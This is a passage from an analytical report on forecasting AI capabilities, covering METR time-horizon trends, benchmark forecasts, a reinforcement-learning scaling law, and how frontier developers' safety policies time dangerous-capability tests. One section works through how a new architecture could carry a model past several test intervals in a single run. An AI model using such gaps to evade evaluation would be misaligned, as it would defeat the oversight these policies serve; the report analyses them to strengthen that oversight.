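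### The time horizon up to November 2026

METR's other measure, the time horizon, also grew faster after 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every 207 days (about 6.8 months) in Kwa and colleagues' measurements for 2019 to 2025. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

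In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. Doubling every 207 days would have brought it to about 8 hours by November 2026. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, measured a doubling time of about 135 days for the first part of 2025. At that pace, the horizon would have reached 23 hours, close to the new figure. Here too, a trend fitted to recent models was much more accurate than one fitted to the whole history.

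The comparison is imperfect because METR changed the tasks. In January, METR (2026) had already found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Two independent studies have checked how much these problems matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

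*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An AI system therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The acceleration is more convincing because it happened on a harder part of the scale. In the data Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes in October 2024. The best models had therefore crossed the easy part of the scale before the trend sped up.

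The trend's implications are less clear for work that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's new tests that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

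Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts greatly overstate what models do in real research. He compared horizons at 80% reliability, using ECI scores to estimate METR's measure for current models. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Some of this gap comes from the conversion, which extends METR's curve beyond most of its data. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and real projects contain vague instructions and unfamiliar systems that a benchmark leaves out. An accurate forecast of benchmark results can therefore still mislead people who read it as a forecast about jobs or dangers.

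### How people's forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025 and fitted their line to records up to o1, so the forecasts were an early test of the old trend. They predicted that in January 2026 a model would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available scaffold.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored about 74% on a public leaderboard that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold. So the simple-scaffold forecast was about 20 points too low, and the other was about 6 points too high. The leaderboard's scaffold differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but that is unlikely to explain 20 points. Scaffolds mattered less than they had expected, since the two forecasts were 33 points apart and the two results only about 7.

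Their method predicted a Chatbot Arena rating from the date, then a test score from the rating, so it is possible to see which step failed. Google announced a rating of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The fitted line gives only about 1392 for that month, and would not have reached 1501 until 2027. With the actual rating, the second formula gives:

1/(1 + e^(−0.0131 × (1501 − 1388))) = 81%

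Gemini 3 Pro actually scored about 74% in the minimal scaffold. The comparison is approximate because Chatbot Arena has changed how it calculates ratings, but most of the error seems to have come from the first step, the forecast of general ability. General ability rose faster than the old trend line, while the relationship between ability and coding score changed much less. This supports Ruan and colleagues' idea that training recipes mostly affect how quickly models gain ability and have less effect on which abilities go together.

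Pimpale and colleagues had forecast scores on Cybench, the set of security exercises, of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best one. Both forecasts were too low, as Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 82% in Anthropic's own tests. Their third forecast was a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 0 is the score of the starting program and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. RE-Bench scores depend heavily on how many hours and attempts a model gets, so only a run with the same limits could show whether this forecast was right.

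Other forecasters expected too much. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs could bring an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Developers had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal, but this had not produced a very large jump.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the same kind of error at first. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was 75%. Another commenter read its curve as predicting a time horizon of 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the actual time horizon didn't reach 3 hours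 until April 2026.

The scenario has looked better since. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. It was too cautious about revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. He did better on the time horizon at 80% reliability. He predicted 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October, while most forecasters expected 3.

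### Errors from the new method and errors from caution

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress changes test scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

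The first error came from the change in training methods. Averaging the two trends was a reasonable response, because three or four reasoning models were too few to show that the new pace would continue. The second error came from reading an S-shaped curve as a straight line, which leads forecasters to underestimate progress when scores are low, whatever the training method.

Some forecasts were too cautious for other reasons. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them. No trend line pointed to 2054, and o1 had already been out for three months when the survey was taken. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He was relying on a belief about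 the nature of research rather than an extrapolation, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

A forecaster can also overcorrect for an apparent error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, revisited a forecast less than two months old. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that recent growth had been faster and forecast 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the time horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

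In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and few long ones remained. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

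Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours in November is close to the original forecast and far below the revised one. But it comes from the new set of tasks, which may give shorter horizons than the old set. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 5 hours on the new tasks in February, compared with 12 on the old ones. The 100-hour forecast might therefore look better if METR could still use the old tasks. Forecasters should specify the version of the test as well as the date, or they may be unable to tell later whether the forecast was right.

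### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Developers can forecast a large pretraining run from small ones because they have a formula for how loss falls with scale. When reasoning models arrived, outsiders had no such formula for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart in which accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the compute axis had no numbers, so nobody else could use it to make forecasts.

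A formula backed by large experiments came 13 months later, in October 2025, with *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply R rises from R₀ to A.

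In reinforcement learning, the performance ceiling depends on the training recipe, and a method that improves quickly at first may have a low ceiling. This is the main difference from the pretraining law, where developers usually treat the floor on loss as a property of the text.

In an invented example, two methods start from a model that solves 30% of the problems, and both have a steepness of 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 65% and a midpoint of 5,000.

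| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.0% | 45.6% |
| 20,000 | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| 100,000 | 49.8% | 63.3% |

A developer that stopped every test at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast method and lose more than 13 points in the full run. The study found real cases of this, such as letting a model write longer answers, which slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Many other choices, such as how the training procedure averages and normalises its error signal, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

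The formula can reveal such a reversal early only if the test run is long enough, because well below the midpoint the curve is nearly the same for many combinations of ceiling and midpoint. Suppose the steepness is 1, and one method can gain 20 points in total with a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, while another can gain 50 points with a midpoint of 25,000. After 500 GPU-hours, both have gained about 1 point. They differ by only 0.03 points, which is too little for any test to measure, even though they will end up 30 points apart.

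For this reason, the successful forecasts covered only small increases in compute. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest, a factor of two. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, a factor of just under three. The pretraining forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 covered factors of 1,000 or more.

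These forecasts also used data from the model that the researchers wanted to know about, whereas OpenAI and Meta had used smaller models. The larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling, so a developer cannot simply assume that a large model will have the same ceiling as a small one. The formula does not predict the starting level, ceiling, midpoint or steepness, which have to be measured. To forecast a finished reasoning model before pretraining it, a developer would have to predict how all four change with the size and quality of the pretrained model.

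The main tests used held-out problems from the same mathematics collection as the training set, so a ceiling measured on them may not apply to other subjects. A developer worried about cyberattacks would have to run the experiment on cyber tasks, or find out how much of the gain in mathematics and programming carries over to those tasks.

Companies may have had their own formulas before October 2025, but nobody else had one while the best ECI score rose from 136.6 to 150.3, an increase that would have taken more than two years at the old pace. A simple line through the first few reasoning models had become usable about six months before the formula appeared. The line did not explain why the models were improving, but using it did not require access to anyone's training runs.

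## How much warning safety policies need and what forecasts have given

The amount of warning a developer needs depends on how long its safeguards take to prepare. When Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it was already preparing AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse. They included security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model. Anthropic activated them 20 months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It may not have worked on them for all of that time, but a forecast that arrives a few weeks before the danger leaves too little time to prepare such protections.

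### Test intervals and safety buffers

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied more on frequent testing than on prediction. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even mid-training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In his *prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* that year, chief executive Dario Amodei said regular testing was meant to keep the company from creating dangerous capabilities without knowing it.

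Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times the effective compute between a model that just triggered a test and one that was really dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering a test, the next test would come at four times its effective compute. Reaching the dangerous level would still take 1.5 times (6/4) as much effective compute as the model had at that second test. Training could continue within that margin while the tests ran, but Anthropic would pause if a test was triggered and the next level's protections weren't ready.

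The policy also required an internal forecast before each training run, including the probability that the model would reach the next safety level. These forecasts only informed executives and the board, and did not commit the company to any action. The buffer also depended on a forecast that no dangerous ability would appear within a sixfold increase. This is the compute-gap assumption that Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can justify.

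A year later, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. In its review of the first year, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. A new training method could end that smooth improvement.

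Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for full testing. It defined effective compute by how well a pretrained model performed on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect of training after pretraining or of better tools, so the policy required a full test once six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. It also asked for informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next round.

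This version of the policy took effect in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 1.7 of the policy's fourfold intervals. Under a literal reading of the rules, a developer could have added that entire gain after pretraining without setting off the compute trigger. The time-based trigger would still have required a test within six months, and the officer responsible for the policy could have ordered a full test sooner.

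*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full test was due. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied to some of the criticism and conceded that earlier tests had significantly underestimated the models' abilities, but said the models were too far from the thresholds for the error to matter. That defence gets weaker as each generation of models comes closer to the thresholds.

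Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. As of December 2026, the version in force is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It schedules assessments mainly at regular intervals, with a public Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

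Anthropic has also changed its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to stop development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy commits it to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. A correct early warning therefore now leads to a report and a judgement, whereas in 2023 it would have led to a pause unless the protections were ready.

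OpenAI and Google DeepMind started with similar rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough, so it covered at least the breakthroughs that OpenAI recognised. Its forecasts were meant to provide lead time for safety and security work. The April 2025 version ties testing to planned deployments instead of a compute multiple.

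Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 the framework moved to alert thresholds, which are test results meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company still has to estimate how far a model could advance between rounds to set these thresholds.

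### What European law asks for

Only the European Union has come close to making forecasting a legal duty. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's criterion for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion once its training reaches 10^25 operations. Developers therefore have to forecast compute, which is easy because they plan their own training runs.

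The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to define tiers of risk, usually by capability, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed.

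Signing is voluntary, but the Code is the main way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Signatories must also set trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development. They must allow a safety margin for improvements that come after an assessment.

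The Code sets no standard of accuracy for the dates, so a developer could forecast badly repeatedly and still comply, provided it explained itself each time. The explanations are still useful because a regulator can check whether a forecast assumes that training methods will stay the same, and ask what date the developer would give if they changed.

### How one run can skip a test

A new architecture can take a model past several test intervals in a single training run, even if the run uses no more compute than the last one. Take the 2023 rule of a test at every fourfold increase, and suppose a new architecture is worth 29 times the compute of the old one, which is the larger of the two gains Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer over the LSTM. The number of intervals crossed is:

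log(29)/log(4) = 2.4

A developer that had measured the gain only in smaller runs might have found the lower figure, 7.9, and would have expected to cross log(7.9)/log(4), or 1.5, intervals. It would have planned one test during the run, although two would be due.

A developer that tests only the finished model loses the buffer. Suppose the old model was just below the level that trips the test, and the dangerous level is six times higher. After a 29-fold gain, the new model finishes at almost five times the dangerous level (29/6). A 7.9-fold gain would still have put it at 1.3 times that level.

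Testing during training would help a lot. The table shows the run's progress, assuming that the gain grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as it did for the transformer, and that a partly trained model performs as well as a finished model trained with the same compute.

| Share of the run completed | Effective compute, relative to the old model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | The new model matches the old one |
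| 24% | 4 | The first test falls due and trips |
| 32% | 6 | The model reaches the dangerous level |
| 65% | 16 | A second test would fall due |
| 100% | 29 | The run ends |

In a 90-day run at a steady pace, the first test falls due on day 21, eight days before the model becomes dangerous on day 29. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for full testing and the decision that follows, so the developer would have to pause the run while it tested.

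The timing also depends on how the developer measures effective compute. If it multiplies the operations used so far by the 7.9-fold gain it estimated from small runs, it will expect to reach four times the old model's effective compute about halfway through the run. By then the actual figure is about 11 times, well past the buffer. If it instead infers effective compute from the model's actual loss, as the 2023 policy suggested, the test is due 24% of the way through the run, whatever the developer had predicted. Tracking the loss takes almost no extra work and protects against a wrong forecast of the gain.

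Testing a model during training protects less well against other surprises. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model tested partway through may lack abilities that later fine-tuning will bring out, and that performance may not rise in step with compute in the middle of a run. It planned to do some fine-tuning before each test. A test during pretraining would still miss whatever large-scale reinforcement learning adds afterwards. It could also mislead if a new architecture were better at a dangerous task than its loss implied.

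The example is extreme. No recent architecture with a published comparison comes near a 29-fold gain over the transformer, and a developer would probably test a new design at medium scale before using it in a full run. Each test would give the developer a chance to notice that the gain was growing.

### Forecasts made a generation ahead

Developers have made several forecasts about dangerous capabilities, and those covering only the next model or two have been fairly accurate. In September 2023, Anthropic said that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and they did 20 months later. In the same document, Anthropic saw a real risk that its next generation of models would qualify as ASL-3. Anthropic released that generation, Claude 3, in 2024 under the existing level.

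Anthropic said in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, in February 2025, that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 protections because of its abilities in biology and related fields. That model was Claude Opus 4. The same month, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July, it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it reserves for models with that ability.

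Both companies' forecasts therefore gave them three to five months' warning. The companies made these forecasts from their own latest results, after reasoning models had arrived, so training methods did not change between the forecast and the outcome.

The outcomes are weaker evidence than they appear. Both companies raised their safeguards as a precaution because they could no longer rule out the danger, and neither claimed to have shown that its model had crossed the threshold. The company that made the forecast also decided whether it had come true. In a stricter test, someone else would define the threshold beforehand and test the model against it afterwards.

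### Forecasts made years ahead

Developers and researchers have asked outside experts for longer-range forecasts. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself) and reasoning about itself. It found no strong dangerous capabilities, and asked professional forecasters when AI would score highly on such tests. Their median answers ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

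The hacking forecasts look reasonable so far. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each, and Anthropic said the model had exhausted nearly all tests of this type. But Cybench is a different set of exercises from Google DeepMind's, and scoring the forecasts properly would require the same tasks under the same conditions. A window of up to five years could also hide a large effect from reasoning training, so it is unclear whether the new method changed the dates.

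A 2025 forecast about biology was far off. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

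Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, seemed to have reached it within months of the survey. That would make most of the experts' forecasts at least five years too late.

o3 was a reasoning model, so the change of method probably contributed. It cannot explain the whole miss. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues found that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities and that o3 scored 43.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2024 without large-scale reasoning training, had already beaten the virologists' average. Anyone who thought that expert performance was five years off was mostly wrong about the models that already existed. Running the test first and asking for forecasts second would have removed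 much of the error.

The test consists of written questions, so a high score does not show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. The experts' 1.5% is also a judgement that nobody can check against an outcome.

Forecasts about autonomy are harder still to score, because the thresholds keep changing. In 2023, Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold included early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without help, defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. In 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities did not justify ASL-3, made them a checkpoint for further tests, and added a threshold for automated AI research. It revised the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasons for each revision are sensible, but there is now nothing to compare with a 2023 forecast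 of when a model would cross the autonomy threshold.

### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent surprise was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Anthropic described the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws as a "step-change" in the system card, which reports the model's test results.

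In one test, Anthropic measured how well models could attack the web browser Firefox. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had found many crashes in Firefox but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. For the test, Anthropic gave models 50 kinds of crash in a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine that lacked some of its usual defences, and ran five trials on each. Mythos Preview produced working attacks very reliably. Nearly all of these attacks used the same two flaws, so a model that learned to exploit only those two could do well on the test. When both flaws were removed, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

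An outside tester also ran an early version of the model on a simulated corporate network. The model completed an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in its ability to exploit flaws. The practical gain in discovering flaws was less clear. If a policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, a seven-month error means a dangerous ability can arrive at least one full reporting cycle earlier than forecast.

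Opus 4.6 could find flaws but could seldom exploit them. This was a warning of a kind, because finding a flaw is a natural precursor to exploiting it. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, about two months before the danger appeared, so a developer that needed half a year to prepare would have had to start before the precursor appeared.

Whether a new training method caused the jump is unclear. The system card attributes the identifiable gains in the model's *general* ability to advances by human researchers, but does not disclose the details. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model fits the trend given its greater size and the time that had passed, but regards the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in itself. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's general scores, estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two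 months, but leaves open whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

These explanations call for different changes to forecasting. If size was the cause, Anthropic could have foreseen much of the jump by fitting a curve to its own smaller models, and outsiders missed it only because they didn't know the model's size. If a new method was the cause, that curve might have missed the jump too. Or Anthropic may have trained the model more heavily on software, which a general trend would not capture. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Anthropic has not published the model's compute or training methods.

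### Watching for acceleration

A developer can track how fast capabilities are improving and respond when the pace increases, instead of predicting when a model will reach a given level. This doesn't require knowing which new method is coming, because any method that matters should speed up progress.

The current Anthropic policy applies this idea to automated AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. AI research by AI systems must also be a plausible reason for the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. At double speed, one year brings two years of normal progress. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain together, so a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9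 × 9).

That example also shows why the timing of tests should depend on the speed of progress. Effective compute normally triples between two reports six months apart, but at double speed it grows ninefold, which is more than the sixfold buffer of 2023.

To measure how fast AI capabilities are improving, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new record, fits one straight line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. When it first published the measure, with Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models it used to separate the earlier models from the later ones. The range is wide because few models set records and most benchmarks were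 too easy for Mythos Preview.

Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The people behind the advances Anthropic could identify said in interviews that they had worked without significant help from AI. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute for experiments, and Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Several contributions by the model that were first reported as major had also turned out to be smaller than they seemed.

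The decision therefore depended more on the cause of the acceleration than on its size. Anthropic admitted that its most direct evidence, the interviews, was also the evidence it was least able to support publicly.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team found a twofold speed-up on well-defined tasks since October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025, according to the same article.

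The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the 1.4 figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

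Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is awkward for safety policy, because the details most useful for judging whether a new method has changed the trend are also the most valuable to competitors.

### Whether a change of speed comes too late

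A forecaster can detect that progress has sped up only after models score above the old trend line. Suppose a developer's best score normally rises 13 points a year, as Anthropic's did on the public index until September 2025, and that ordinary variation can put a model 5 points above the line. If the pace doubles, scores take 5/13 of a year, or nearly five months, to exceed that range. By then they have risen 10 points, which used to take more than nine months.

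The delay is longer if the aim is to learn what AI itself contributes. Anthropic noted in the system card that the slope leading up to a model reflects the help earlier models gave in building it. The new model's own contribution appears only in its successors.

Events in 2026 support the objection. In August, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

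In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. So almost four months after 15 July, informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

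Supporters of this approach can argue that a developer does not have to wait for the slope of the scores to change. Anthropic's threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, so staff surveys, usage data and experiments can count as earlier evidence. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Developers also see their own models before anyone else. Axios described a stronger internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, which would not appear on a trend line of public models.

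A late signal can also be useful if the danger is still ahead. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, and Mowshowitz points out that simply extending the trend puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If that is roughly right, learning of the acceleration five months late still leaves some time to act, though far less than the 20 months between Anthropic's first ASL-3 plans and their activation.

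The reply works less well for sudden jumps in a single skill, because an overall index can miss them. Even if the index jumps too, it gives no advance warning when both jumps come with the same model. Anthropic first reported the bend in its index in the system card for Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had led the company to restrict access.
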